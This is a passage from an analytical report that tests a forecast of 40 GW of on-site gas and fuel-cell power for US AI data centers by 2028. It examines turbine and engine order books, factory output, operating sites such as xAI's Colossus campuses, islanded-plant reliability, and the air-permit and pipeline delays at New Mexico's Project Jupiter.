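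Timing is more doubtful. A turbine ordered in the second quarter of 2026 may not be delivered until 2030 or later. Engines ordered at the same time could arrive in 2027 or 2028, so when the 75 GW arrives depends heavily on the split between turbines and engines. Holbrook and colleagues chart a sharp shift toward engines but give no totals in the text.

For 40 GW of IT capacity, about 66 GW of generators have to be running, which is 88% of the orders. For 40 GW of generators, 53% is enough. Suppose that 90% of the orders are for the US, 80% of those arrive in time, and developers get 85% of those running by the end of 2028:

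75 GW × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.85 ≈ 46 GW of generators

46 GW ÷ 1.64 ≈ 28 GW of IT capacity

None of those percentages is pessimistic, but together they reduce the total by almost two-fifths. The forecast holds if it refers to generator capacity, but it is 12 GW too high if it refers to power for computing.

Later orders could make up some of the difference. A high-speed engine that takes 24 months to arrive must be ordered by about the end of 2026 to run in 2028, but one that takes 15 months could be ordered as late as the summer of 2027. Buyers would need to keep ordering at close to the second quarter's pace, and manufacturers would need spare capacity to build the machines.

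The project trackers neither confirm nor contradict the 75 GW of orders. In October, Cleanview counted 20.7 GW of on-site plants operating or under construction, so at least 54 GW of the orders must be for plants where it had seen no construction. That is possible because buyers order generators long before construction starts. Global Energy Monitor's list gives a loose upper limit on the orders. More than half of the projects on it have no named manufacturer, and if more than half of the capacity also lacks one, manufacturers are named for less than 95 GW of the 189 GW listed.

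### What the manufacturers report

GE Vernova has the largest published order book. In July GE Vernova (2026) reported 116 GW of gas turbines under contract. In the third quarter it signed another 11 GW and shipped 5 GW, bringing the total to 122 GW. That is almost twice the 62 GW that GE Vernova (2025) reported a year earlier. ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026) reports that the company signed 52 GW in the first nine months of 2026, more than two and a half years' output at its current rate.

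These totals are worldwide, cover every kind of customer, and combine firm orders with slot reservations, which are deposits that hold a place on the production line. Ehsan reports that GE Vernova has about 100 gas customers in 25 countries, and that 20% of them are buying for data centers. If those customers also had 20% of the gigawatts, they would account for about 24 GW. Their share of capacity could be quite different, though, because a single AI campus can order as much as several small utilities.

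GE Vernova's factories reached a rate of 20 GW a year in the third quarter. The company plans to produce 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. If output rises steadily between those dates, the company will finish building everything already under contract in about the middle of 2031. That fits Strazik's statement that it has begun selling slots for 2032.

Siemens Energy is in a similar position. At the end of March 2026 it had about 60 GW of turbine orders, and its factories were "booked out" until its 2028 fiscal year, according to S&P Global. It expected orders and reservations together to reach 90 to 100 GW by the end of September. Reservations become firm orders within six to twelve months on average. In the last quarter of 2025 the company turned 12 GW of reservations into orders and took 12 GW of new ones, and 40% of the quarter's orders came from the US, according to tEDmag's *Siemens Energy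 Reports Q1 FY 2026 Earnings*. So most of its turbines are probably for customers outside the US.

| Manufacturer | Orders | Recent yearly output | Planned yearly output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 122 GW with reservations | 20 GW | 24 GW in 2028, 30 GW in 2030 |
| Siemens Energy | 90–100 GW with reservations, expected by September 2026 | About 20 GW | Over 30 GW by 2028–30 |
| INNIO (engines) | – | 3.5 GW in 2025 | About 10 GW by 2030 |
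| Caterpillar (large engines) | – | – | Nearly 3 times the 2024 level |
| Caterpillar (Solar turbines) | – | 0.6 GW, average for 2020–24 | 2.5 times the 2024 level by 2030 |
| Bloom Energy | 3.8 GW for on-site AI power | – | 2 GW by the end of 2026 |
| Wärtsilä (engines) | 0.8 GW for US data centers in December 2025 | – | Expanding, no figure |

The engine makers' plans have grown the most. In December 2025 Caterpillar intended to double its engine output by 2030, and nine months later SemiAnalysis put Caterpillar's target at almost triple the 2024 level. Wärtsilä, a Finnish company that also makes ship engines, had promised only small increases because it wanted to see whether data center demand would last. By September Holbrook and colleagues listed it among the companies expanding faster than GE Vernova. INNIO makes the Jenbacher engines at Shackelford, and that single order equals about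 eight months of its 2025 production capacity.

Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico accounts for 2.45 GW of Bloom's 3.8 GW of fuel cell orders, or almost two-thirds, and a court has halted the project's air permit. Google's Wyoming campus, at 0.9 GW, and a Nebius site, at 0.3 GW, make up most of the rest. At 2 GW a year, Bloom would need just under two years to fill these orders.

### Factory output against the forecast

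About 5 GW of on-site generators were running in October 2026. Developers need another 35 GW by the end of 2028 if the forecast of 40 GW refers to generator capacity, or 61 GW if it refers to IT capacity. The table estimates how much some of the main manufacturers will build in 2027 and 2028. It assumes that GE Vernova and Siemens Energy both stay at 20 GW in 2027, that Siemens Energy's expansion comes after 2028, and that INNIO grows linearly. It uses GE Vernova's 20% share of data center customers to estimate both turbine makers' sales to US data centers.

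| Manufacturer | World output, 2027–28 | Assumed for US data centers |
|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova and Siemens Energy | 84 GW | 17 GW |
| INNIO | 13.5 GW | 13.5 GW |
| Bloom Energy | 4 GW | 4 GW |
| Boom Supersonic | 1.2 GW | 1.2 GW |
| Total | 103 GW | 36 GW |

The 36 GW is just enough for the lower target. The figure is generous in some respects, because INNIO and Bloom also sell to other customers, Boom was still testing its turbine in December 2025, and machines that leave a factory late in 2028 won't be running by the end of the year. But the table leaves out Caterpillar, Wärtsilä, Cummins, Mitsubishi, Doosan and a dozen smaller suppliers, as well as refurbished turbines and machines that developers received in 2026 but haven't started.

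The missing suppliers could plausibly offset the generous assumptions, so the factories can probably supply 40 GW of generators. To reach 40 GW of IT capacity, the factories would have to supply about 25 GW beyond the table's total, or data centers would have to outbid utilities for a far larger share of the big turbines, most of which already have buyers.

SemiAnalysis also forecasts that potential demand for on-site equipment will pass 50 GW a year by 2029, which looks even harder to supply. The five companies in the table have published plans to build about 70 GW that year for all their customers worldwide.

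### The turbine boom of 1997 to 2002

GE Vernova and Siemens Energy have mostly chosen to increase output at their existing factories rather than build new ones, even though turbine makers have six years of sales on order and prices have risen by half. Pandey and colleagues attribute this choice to two earlier collapses.

From 1997, power companies such as Calpine, Duke and NRG ordered turbines in bulk. Several US states had opened their electricity markets to new competitors, and the dotcom boom had convinced many people that computers would need vast amounts of power. An influential paper of the time was titled "The Internet Begins with Coal". GE shipped more than 60 GW of turbines in 2001, and Siemens passed 20 GW in 2002. Then the dotcom bubble burst, the energy trader Enron collapsed in scandal, and new orders dried up.

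Sales later settled at around 20 GW a year for GE and 15 GW for Siemens. They fell again between 2017 and 2022, to lows of under 10 GW each. GE Vernova's target of 30 GW for 2030 is ambitious compared with its recent sales, but it is half of what GE shipped in 2001.

Signed orders don't guarantee that AI power demand will match forecasts. Buyers in 2001 also had signed orders and cited computers as a source of demand. Turbine makers are better protected this time. Utilities and other traditional buyers make up 80% of GE Vernova's customers, and many would be glad of an earlier slot if its data center customers left. Engine and fuel cell makers depend more on AI and have fewer utilities waiting to replace those orders.

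Manufacturers also profit from expanding cautiously, because scarcity lets them raise prices. GE Vernova and Siemens Energy are returning much of the proceeds to shareholders. GE Vernova returned $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and Siemens Energy has announced a further share buyback of up to €9 billion, according to Windkraft-Journal's *Alle Finanzziele erreicht* (2026). Siemens Energy is also expanding, and tEDmag's *Siemens Energy Achieves Record Orders Revenue Profitability* attributes the company's highest quarterly revenue so far partly to added capacity.

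Suppliers would limit even a turbine maker that wanted to expand faster. In the West, Precision Castparts, Howmet, Consolidated Precision Products and Doncasters make most turbine blades, which have to survive extreme heat and speed. These four companies, which also supply jet engine makers, are much smaller than their customers. The pandemic hit their aviation business hard, and they would suffer most if they expanded for an AI boom that ended. Some of their materials are also scarce, including yttrium, which is subject to Chinese export controls. Piston engine makers can expand faster, partly because their engines run at lower temperatures and consist largely of ordinary iron, steel and aluminum.

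### From order to working plant

A binding order commits the buyer to pay, but the buyer may not have a data center to power. Holbrook and colleagues report that some buyers have paid deposits on turbines, mostly from GE Vernova and Siemens Energy, without having a site for them. Some of these buyers hope to sell their places in line, and others had a project that failed.

The clearest public example of such a resale was priced 16% above the original fixed price, or 46% above it with all costs included. The buyer gets a turbine within about two years instead of five. At $1,000 per kilowatt, a 46% premium on the 1.64 GW of generators for a 1 GW site would be roughly $750 million. A cloud company that has already bought its chips would earn that back in less than four weeks of operation, so resale prices could rise much further before deterring such buyers.

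Whether resale hurts the forecast depends on the buyer. A turbine becomes more likely to be running in 2028 if a speculator sells it to a developer with a finished building. If a utility buys it, the turbine supplies the grid and no longer counts as behind-the-meter power. SemiAnalysis matches orders to projects, which should exclude buyers without a site, but a project can still fail after SemiAnalysis has counted it.

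Announcements are hard to match when companies don't name the site. INNIO's engine sale, VoltaGrid's supply contract and the plans for the Shackelford campus all describe the same 2.3 GW. Without the customer's name and the location, someone adding up capacity could easily count such a plant two or three times.

Generators that arrive still need transformers to change the voltage and switchgear to control and protect the circuits. Holbrook and colleagues think the main equipment shortage is moving from generators to these parts. Much of this equipment is standardized, and data centers use it in their own electrical systems, so a developer who builds a power plant beside a data center buys from the same suppliers for both. Batteries add to the demand on those suppliers. The chief financial officer of Liberty Energy, which builds on-site plants, said in July that its data center clients install,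 on average, half as much battery power as gas power.

By July 2026, GE Vernova's electrical equipment business had received more than $5 billion in data center orders that year, more than double its total for all of 2025. GE Vernova has also agreed to buy Trench, which makes parts for high-voltage networks, but ServerNews reports that the deal is not expected to close until the end of 2027.

Grid-connected projects also need transformers and switchgear, so the shortage alone doesn't favor the grid. But installing a fuel cell in a few weeks doesn't save time if its transformer will take a year to arrive.

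Labor is the other limit on installation. SemiAnalysis estimates that US data center construction will be 288,000 workers short in 2027. Installing engines requires electricians and millwrights, as does building the data center next door. Large combined-cycle plants need boilermakers, and the US has only 10,200. Fuel cells avoid the scarcest trades. Developers can also order prewired electrical rooms, which cut on-site labor by about 63% but still need switchgear.

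## The record of plants already running

Manufacturers can probably build 40 GW of generators by the end of 2028, but developers also have to turn them into power plants that run large data centers day and night. The evidence that developers can do this comes from a handful of sites, the oldest of which opened in September 2024.

### What developers have built

xAI, which SpaceX acquired in February 2026, runs the two largest. In SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its stock market listing, the company says it brought the first cluster online in 122 days at Colossus 1 and 91 days at Colossus 2. It compares this with about two years for a new 100 MW data center. The comparison is a little unfair to other developers, because xAI put both clusters in existing buildings.

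At Colossus 1, on-site power was a temporary source until grid power arrived. Aerial photos showed 35 turbines at the peak. Tom's Hardware reported that xAI planned to remove about half of its temporary generators when the first phase moved to grid power. By May 2026, 12 turbines remained, with a capacity of about 198 MW, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*. Cleanview believes the site also had 300 MW of grid power, because satellite images showed a second substation. But Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) cites a Memphis newspaper's August report that the city utility supplied less than 160 MW to both of xAI's Memphis campuses, so the second substation may not have been in use.

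Colossus 2 is also in Memphis, but its power plant is just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. According to SemiAnalysis, xAI bought a former Duke Energy plant there and ran power lines to the data center. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that xAI had 200 MW running six months after it bought the data center building in March 2025. The Southaven plant grew from 18 mobile turbines in the summer of 2025 to about 59 in mid-May 2026, with a capacity of 1.3 GW. At that point Colossus 2 had no utility power.

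xAI has been changing the Southaven fleet since then. Mississippi has approved 41 permanent turbines with a capacity of 1.2 GW, and xAI has apparently installed eight of them, the converted jet engines in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines*. In August, Dexter (2026), in *Илон Маск сдался*, reported that xAI would remove 69 turbines powering Colossus. A month later dozens of temporary turbines were still running, according to Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. Adding the 1.3 GW of mobile turbines to the 1.2 GW of permanent ones would therefore overstate the plant's size.

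In December 2026 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the region's federal power company, announced that Colossus 2 was connected to its grid, according to IT之家's *马斯克宣布 SpaceX Colossus 2 数据中心接入美国最大公共电网，新增近 1 吉瓦供电* (2026). The country's largest off-grid data center had by then run for about 15 months without a grid connection. Musk said the connection would add almost 1 GW, but Voltgrid News pointed out that the only load TVA's board was known to have approved was "more than 100 MW". xAI plans to keep on-site gas as the main source while the grid's share grows.

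In Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe finished ten turbines for OpenAI and Oracle in January 2026, 13 months after its first turbine order. The turbines total 360 MW and let OpenAI train models before the campus has its full grid connection.

Vantage Data Centers took longer to build a smaller plant in Sterling, Virginia. Cleanview's *Vantage VA2* describes eight turbines, totaling 132 MW, that supply 96 MW of IT capacity without a grid connection. Vantage applied for its air permit 11 months before construction started, and construction took 29 months. Vantage is on the local utility's waiting list and says grid power will eventually replace the turbines.

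Meta's two Socrates plants in New Albany, Ohio, will deliver 200 MW each. Pandey and colleagues list 15 turbines of three different models and 15 piston engines at Socrates South, and conclude that the builder, Williams, took whatever equipment it could get on time. In June, Cleanview expected both plants to be in service by the end of September.

The Shackelford County campus is much larger than any of these. On September 10, 2026, Holbrook and colleagues wrote that OpenAI would "imminently" start operating there, 11 months after the engine order. Cleanview expected most of the power to arrive in 2027.

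| Site | On-site generators | What they supply | Time to build | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 198 MW left in May 2026 | Part of about 1 GW of computing at both Colossus sites | 122 days to first cluster | Running, with grid power |
| Colossus 2 | 1.3 GW in May 2026 | Most of the same 1 GW | 91 days to first cluster | Running, connected to the grid by December 2026 |
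| Abilene | 360 MW | Training before the full grid connection | 13 months from first order | Complete in January 2026 |
| Vantage, Virginia | 132 MW | 96 MW of IT capacity | 29 months of construction | Running off-grid |
| Socrates South and North | 306 MW at South | 200 MW each | – | Due by September 2026 |
| Shackelford County | 2.3 GW ordered | 1.4 GW of IT capacity | About 11 months from order to planned start | About to start in September 2026 |

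### Whether 3 GW was already running

In SemiAnalysis's September article, Holbrook and colleagues first write that US IT capacity running on behind-the-meter power will reach about 3 GW by the end of 2026, but later write that 3 GW is already running.

The year-end version fits the other evidence better. In June the two Colossus sites had about 1.0 GW of computing, some of it on grid power, and Vantage had 0.1 GW. Abilene's 0.36 GW of turbines could support at most 0.26 GW of computing, assuming Shackelford's allowance for cooling and no spare turbines. Cleanview had found only these four plants operating, and together they supported less than 1.4 GW of computing.

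Cleanview's October count of generators is consistent with 3 GW of computing, but Thomas's statement that capacity had nearly doubled since June implies only about 2.4 GW. So SemiAnalysis was probably too early in saying that 3 GW was running in early September, but its year-end forecast looks likely to be about right.

### Keeping an islanded plant running

When a power plant on the grid fails, hundreds of others make up for it, but an islanded site needs its own spares. Engineers call a plant N+1 if it can lose one unit and still meet full demand, and N+1+1 if it can do so while another unit is out for maintenance.

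At the 200 MW site that Pandey and colleagues describe, 23 of the 26 engines normally run at about four-fifths of their 11 MW capacity, and three are spare. If a running engine fails, the other 22 each raise their output slightly, so the site doesn't have to wait for a spare to start. The table extends the example to more failures.

| Situation | Engines running | Available power | Load on each engine |
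|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, with three spare | 23 | 253 MW | 79% |
| One fails | 22 | 242 MW | 83% |
| Three under repair and four failed | 19 | 209 MW | 96% |
| Three under repair and five failed | 18 | 198 MW | 100%, and 2 MW short |

The site runs short only when eight or more engines are out at once. If each engine is out of service 5% of the time and they fail independently, that happens for about 14 minutes a year. If each is out 10% of the time, it happens for 26 hours a year. A modest error in estimating the engines' reliability can therefore greatly change how long the site runs short.

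Larger machines need more spare capacity for the same reliability. Nine 30 MW turbines have nearly the same total capacity as the 26 engines, but the site runs short when only three are out. At the 5% rate, it would run short for about 73 hours a year. Scheduling maintenance carefully would improve all these figures.

Spare engines don't help when one fault, such as an interruption in the gas supply, stops all of them. Holbrook and colleagues write that one pipeline typically isn't enough. Depending on the site, a developer may need a second pipeline, stored liquefied gas, generators that can also burn another fuel, or spare compressors to maintain gas pressure. Vantage's Virginia site has 51 diesel generators, 40 of which total 110 MW, more than the site's entire IT capacity.

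Because sites cover these risks differently, their overbuild ratios vary:

- Vantage has 1.38 MW of turbines per megawatt of IT capacity, or about 2.5 MW of generators if those 40 diesels count.
- The two Colossus sites had roughly 1.5 MW of turbines per megawatt of computing in mid-2026, plus their grid supply.
- Socrates South has 1.53 MW per megawatt of the site's total demand, so its ratio to IT capacity alone must be higher.

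Shackelford's ratio may be higher than 1.64. Cleanview lists 620 engines there with a combined capacity of 2.58 GW, which gives a ratio of 1.84. At that ratio, 40 GW of IT capacity would need about 74 GW of generators instead of 66 GW.

None of these plants is old enough to show how reliable the machines will be as they age. Holbrook and colleagues cite a Caterpillar engine that needs its first large service after 20,000 running hours and a major overhaul after 80,000. At 8,000 hours a year, the service would come after two and a half years and the overhaul after ten. An engine that had run at that rate since Colossus 1 opened would only now be approaching its first large service.

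### Hours without power

Operators can save money on spares by accepting more downtime.

| Availability | Time without power in a year | Where the figure applies |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 53 minutes | Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, on grid power |
| 99.93% | 6 hours | US grid average |
| 99.9% | 9 hours | Higher target for islanded sites |
| 99.2% | 70 hours | Crusoe and Redwood's site in Nevada, at its rate over seven months |
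| 99% | 88 hours | Lower target for islanded sites, and many of Meta's AI data centers |

Power that is available 99% of the time is out for 82 more hours a year than the average grid supply. For a landlord who already has the chips, those lost hours cost far less than opening a month late.

The number of interruptions matters as well as the total downtime. An interrupted training run has to restart from its last saved state. If each interruption adds an hour of restarting and repeated work, a single 88-hour outage means 89 hours of lost computing, while 88 one-hour outages mean 176. When customers are using a model, even a short outage takes the product offline.

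Microsoft chose its Atlanta site for the reliable utility power there, and says it can therefore do without on-site generators and uninterruptible power supplies for its AI chips. An islanded plant would struggle to match such a grid connection on cost or reliability, so its main advantage is that it can open where one isn't available.

### Loads that swing within a second

Islanded plants must also handle sudden changes in demand. The chips in a training cluster work in step, so their power use rises and falls together. At Colossus 1 the load jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, according to Holbrook and colleagues.

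A generator's spinning parts cushion a jump like this. When demand rises, they give up some of their energy and slow down, which lowers the frequency of the electricity below its normal 60 cycles per second (60 Hz). The more energy they store, the more slowly the frequency falls:

change in frequency per second = 60 Hz × change in load ÷ (2 × stored energy)

Suppose an island has 250 MW of generators running, and their spinning parts store enough energy to supply that output for two seconds. That is 500 megawatt-seconds, so a jump of 20 MW gives:

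60 Hz × 20 ÷ (2 × 500) = 1.2 Hz per second

If nothing corrected the imbalance, the frequency would be off by 0.6 Hz within half a second. Large deviations can trip breakers and make equipment malfunction, so the island has to correct the jump almost at once. With the same two seconds of stored energy, the same jump on the Texas grid at its record demand of 85.5 GW would change the frequency by only about 0.0035 Hz per second.

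Rapid swings can also damage the turbines. If the swings match the natural rate at which a turbine's shaft twists back and forth, the twisting builds up and wears out the shaft. Holbrook and colleagues report that this twisting shortened the life of turbine shafts at Colossus 1. Their report supports the mechanism behind Jigar Shah's warning about turbine wear, but they don't give a figure that would confirm his estimate of how quickly shafts wear out.

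Modern gas turbines burn cleanly only above about half of their rated output, or 35% with upgrades. A sudden drop in computing load can push them below that level, and emissions then rise sharply. Developers have to account for this when they apply for an air permit.

xAI dealt with the swings at Colossus 1 by installing 150 MW of Tesla Megapack batteries as a first phase. It has since added many more. A July satellite image showed 720 Megapacks at its Memphis hub, according to Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center*. If each holds as much as the Megapacks planned for Meta's Bowling Green site, they store about 2.8 gigawatt-hours (GWh). That could run 1 GW of computing and its cooling for around two hours, long enough to start spare turbines but not to wait out a long gas shortage.

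Relying on batteries can make short circuits harder to detect, because batteries connect through inverters, electronics that convert direct current to alternating current. In a short circuit, engines and turbines can supply five to ten times their rated current, and conventional breakers respond to this surge by cutting off the damaged part. Inverters limit batteries, solar panels and fuel cells to roughly 1.2 to 2 times their rated current. A breaker that trips at three times the normal current will work on an island with enough engines but may never trip on one with only batteries and solar.

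| Device | How it works | How long it helps | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | Charges or discharges almost instantly to balance the load | Typically 2–4 hours | Supplies little fault current |
| Flywheel | Stores energy in a heavy spinning wheel and returns it through a generator | 5–30 seconds | Runs out quickly |
| Synchronous condenser | Spins like a generator with no engine attached, which steadies voltage and adds inertia and fault current | Seconds | Stores very little energy |

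The choice depends partly on what the supplier sells. VoltaGrid pairs its engines with synchronous condensers, and Bergen Engines has sold engines with flywheels from a sister company. At xAI's sites, batteries smooth the load while the turbines supply inertia and fault current.

Fuel cells have a shorter record at this scale. Pandey and colleagues reported Bloom Energy's claim that its cells need no extra equipment to handle load swings. But Holbrook and colleagues later learned from industry contacts that Bloom uses about 2 MW of supercapacitors for every 3 MW of fuel cells. Supercapacitors store small amounts of energy and release it quickly. At that ratio, the 2.45 GW of fuel cells planned for Project Jupiter in New Mexico would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, compared with 58 MW in the largest existing installation.

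### The solar site in Nevada

Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials have run a small data center in Sparks, Nevada, since June 2025. It uses 12 MW of solar panels and 63 MWh of used electric car batteries, with the grid as backup. Crusoe reported 99.2% availability over seven months, which means about 41 hours without power. It plans to expand the site to 20 MW.

This shows that used batteries and solar panels can run a small AI site for months. It is weaker evidence for islanded sites, because it is unclear how much the grid contributed to the 99.2%.

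Scaling the design to a gigawatt would take about 38 square miles of panels, at six acres per megawatt. If the panels average a quarter of their rated output over the year, 12 MW of panels produce about 3 MW, which the batteries could supply for 21 hours. In the same proportions, a site that uses 1 GW on average would need 4 GW of panels and 21 GWh of batteries, over seven times what xAI's 720 Megapacks hold.

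Even that would be enough only on average. The site would need more panels, more batteries or another source of power to get through a cloudy week in winter. According to Holbrook and colleagues, it would also need synchronous condensers and inverters that can set the island's frequency.

### From a few plants to 40 GW

The best evidence for the forecast is how quickly xAI expanded Southaven. From March to May 2026 it added 19 mobile turbines there, totaling about 500 MW. At that pace, a company would install 2 GW a year. To meet the forecast, developers would need to add 19 to 61 GW in 2028, depending on how much is running by the end of 2027 and what the 40 GW measures. That would take roughly 10 to 30 campuses expanding at xAI's pace for the whole year.

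Few other developers could copy xAI's method, because it relied on a limited supply of rented turbines. xAI's main rental partner, Solaris, has committed about 1,140 MW to it, or 67% of Solaris's order book. In April 2026 SpaceX also agreed to buy mobile turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion. Vantage's 29 months in Virginia may be a better guide for a developer who builds a permanent plant and a new data center together, although Crusoe took less than half that time with its turbines in Abilene.

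Some commercial evidence suggests that these sites are reliable enough to use. Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for computing at the two Colossus sites, though either side can leave with 90 days' notice. But Holbrook and colleagues mention that people in the market are talking more often about reliability problems. There is much more public information about how fast companies installed the gas plants than about how often the plants failed, which supports Christian Okoye's point that investors lack reliability data.

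xAI's sites make up three quarters of the capacity that was operating in June, so most of the record reflects one company's decisions. It is also mainly a record of bridge power. Both Colossus sites now have grid connections and Abilene is waiting for its full one. The only other plant in Cleanview's June count was Vantage's, at 132 MW. These sites are reasonable evidence that on-site power can open a large data center early, but weak evidence that many gigawatt-scale sites can run for years without the grid.

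Shackelford will be a better test because it is a gigawatt-scale site without a grid connection, built by other companies and powered by hundreds of small engines. Its first summer with most of its engines running will probably be 2027 or 2028. Most developers who want engines running in 2028 will have to order them before they know how well Shackelford works in hot weather.

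## Projects delayed by permits, pipelines and opposition

A developer who has ordered generators still needs permission to run them, gas to fuel them and workers to install them. In November 2026, a campus in New Mexico for Oracle and OpenAI had buildings standing but no air permit for its power plant, no gas pipeline and no electricity.

### The 250-ton line

Regulators judge a new power plant by its potential to emit, which is the amount of each pollutant it would release if it ran at full output all year. For gas plants the main concerns are carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides (NOx), which help form smog. Holbrook and colleagues give the example of a 250 MW plant that releases 0.10 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour:

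250,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.10 g = 219 million g ≈ 241 short tons a year

A plant that could emit 250 tons of any one pollutant normally needs a full federal review. Its developer must install the best available pollution controls, model the effect on local air and usually supply a year of monitoring data. The public gets at least 30 days to comment, and regulators must decide within a year of receiving a complete application. Below 250 tons, the developer needs only a simpler state or county construction permit, although a plant above 100 tons also needs a federal operating permit.

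At the example's emission rate, a plant reaches the 250-ton limit at 259 MW, which is small for an AI campus. The limit is lower for combined-cycle plants and in areas that do not meet the federal ozone standard.

| Location and type of plant | NOx limit before the strictest review | Largest plant under the limit at 0.10 g per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-air areas, simple gas turbines | 250 tons | 259 MW |
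| Clean-air areas, combined-cycle | 100 tons | 104 MW |
| Northern Virginia, Phoenix | 100 tons | 104 MW |
| Chicago, Salt Lake City, Las Vegas | 50 tons | 52 MW |
| Dallas, Houston | 25 tons | 26 MW |

In areas with bad air, a developer whose plant exceeds the emissions limit must also pay nearby polluters to cut 1.1 to 1.5 tons for each ton the plant adds. A 1,000 MW plant in Houston would emit 966 tons at the example's rate, so its developer would need at least 1,060 tons of cuts.

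Better pollution controls let a developer build a larger plant without exceeding the permit threshold. Halving the emission rate doubles the maximum size, to 518 MW in a clean-air area. A developer can also stay under the threshold by accepting an enforceable cap on fuel or running hours. If the developer later needs to lift the cap, regulators review the plant as if it were new.

Another option is to split the plant into two 250 MW plants that emit 241 tons each. Both stay under the threshold if regulators treat them separately, but if regulators count them as one source, the total is 483 tons and the full review applies.

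The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a new turbine rule in January 2026. According to Holbrook and colleagues, it limits NOx to 5 parts per million in the exhaust of new large turbines that run most of the time, whatever kind of permit the plant has. Operators therefore need selective catalytic reduction from the first day, a process in which injected ammonia reacts with the NOx over a catalyst. By the usual conversion, 5 parts per million is about 0.09 grams per kilowatt-hour for a turbine with 35% efficiency, so a plant that only just met the rule would still emit 250 tons of NOx a year at about 290 MW.

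The rule also confirmed that turbines larger than roughly 1 MW can't use a federal exemption for portable engines that stay on a site for less than a year, though piston engines still can.

### Project Jupiter's two turbine plants

Project Jupiter, the New Mexico campus, is designed for 1.3 GW of IT capacity. In November 2025 its developers applied to build two gas plants there, East and West. West would have had 54 turbines totaling about 1,677 MW, and East would have been larger. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, the West application proposed a mix of two turbine models "depending on availability for purchase".

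The state calculated that East could emit 521 tons of NOx a year and West 388 tons. The developers asked for caps of 248.90 tons for East and 249.97 tons for West. If emissions rise in proportion to output, those caps would have limited East to 48% of its maximum annual output and West to 64%. The 1 GW site in the earlier cost estimate used about 61% of what its engines could produce, so West's cap looks workable for a data center, but East's would have required far more spare capacity.

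New Mexico's Environment Department objected that it couldn't practically enforce limits so close to the threshold. The developers lowered both caps to 245 tons, and in January 2026 the department accepted the applications as complete. The public submitted about 7,155 comments. In March the department ordered a hearing and moved its target for a decision from April to July.

On April 27 the developers withdrew both applications and applied to build 2.45 GW of fuel cells instead. They expect the fuel cells to emit about 37 tons of NOx a year, 92% less than the two turbine plants would have emitted under their caps. At full output that is around 0.0016 grams per kilowatt-hour, a rate at which a 16 GW plant would emit less than 250 tons a year. The New Mexico Environment Department had drafted a permit by July 29.

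### The pipeline, the court and the November deadline

Fuel cells solved the NOx problem but still needed gas. In September 2025 the pipeline company Transwestern had agreed to start delivering it by August 15, 2026, through a new line called Green Chile. The campus would depend entirely on this line, which would carry 400,000 MMBtu a day, roughly what 2.45 GW of fuel cells use at full output.

Transwestern first applied to FERC under a fast procedure for routine projects. In March the New Mexico State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross state land. In April FERC staff protested because the state's historic preservation office hadn't cleared the route. Transwestern didn't resolve the protest within the 30 days allowed, so FERC began a full review in May.

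Opponents then used the pipeline to challenge the air permit. In August, the group New Energy Economy asked the state to throw out the application because the pipeline had no legal authorization, Searchlight New Mexico reported. Later that month, the state Supreme Court paused the permit case. On September 1, the justices refused to lift the pause even in part, according to *New Mexico's top court denies Project Jupiter request* (Bowling, 2026).

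On September 17, the New Mexico Supreme Court unanimously lifted the stay on the Project Jupiter permit (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*), so permitting could resume (KSFR, 2026, *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges*).

The pause lasted less than four weeks, but the public hearing was delayed by twelve weeks, from September 14 to December 7. The hearing officer had also recused himself in August after environmental groups alleged bias (Willis, 2026, *Project Jupiter hearing officer recuses after groups allege bias*). The new hearing date fell two weeks after November 23, the state's deadline for deciding on the permit. Neither the department nor the hearing officer would rule on the conflict between the two dates, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit*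 (2026).

The developer, Yucca Growth Infrastructure, waived the deadline, so the state no longer had to decide by November 23. Willis (2026) reported in *Project Jupiter developer waives air permit deadline* that by November 5 the company and the department had also jointly asked to postpone the hearing because the company had revised its application. The developers had not asked for more time before, according to Gentin (2026) in *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*.

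SemiAnalysis has published two very different timelines for the campus. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote that it would have no power until 2029, mainly because of the pipeline. In September, Holbrook and colleagues expected the first gas in April or May 2027 and the full 2.45 GW in mid-2028. By then, FERC was working unusually fast, which probably explains much of the change. Even so, Holbrook and colleagues doubted Transwestern's new date of February 1, 2027. It required a FERC order within about two months, and FERC had approved none of 33 comparable projects before their public comment periods closed.

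The September estimate predates the developers' revised permit application, so mid-2028 now looks optimistic. The developers also can't make up much time by building early. As of October 19, they had not started building the power plant, because they were still waiting for the permit, according to *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (Gentin, 2026).

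Jupiter is only about 3% of the 40 GW forecast. But even though SemiAnalysis had followed the project's filings closely, it changed its estimate of when Jupiter would get first power by more than a year and a half in under three months. Dates for less documented campuses are probably no more reliable, and a change of that size can easily move a site into or out of the end-of-2028 total.

### What opponents and companies argue

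Many objections to Jupiter have little to do with the 250-ton threshold. In comments to the state, Nathan Blackwood wrote that the project would take water New Mexico "does not have to spare". Michael Stracener argued that comparing fuel cells with turbines misses the point, because the developer must show that a plant this large won't harm public health. Julie Tumblety asked for more analysis, more disclosure and safeguards the state can enforce.

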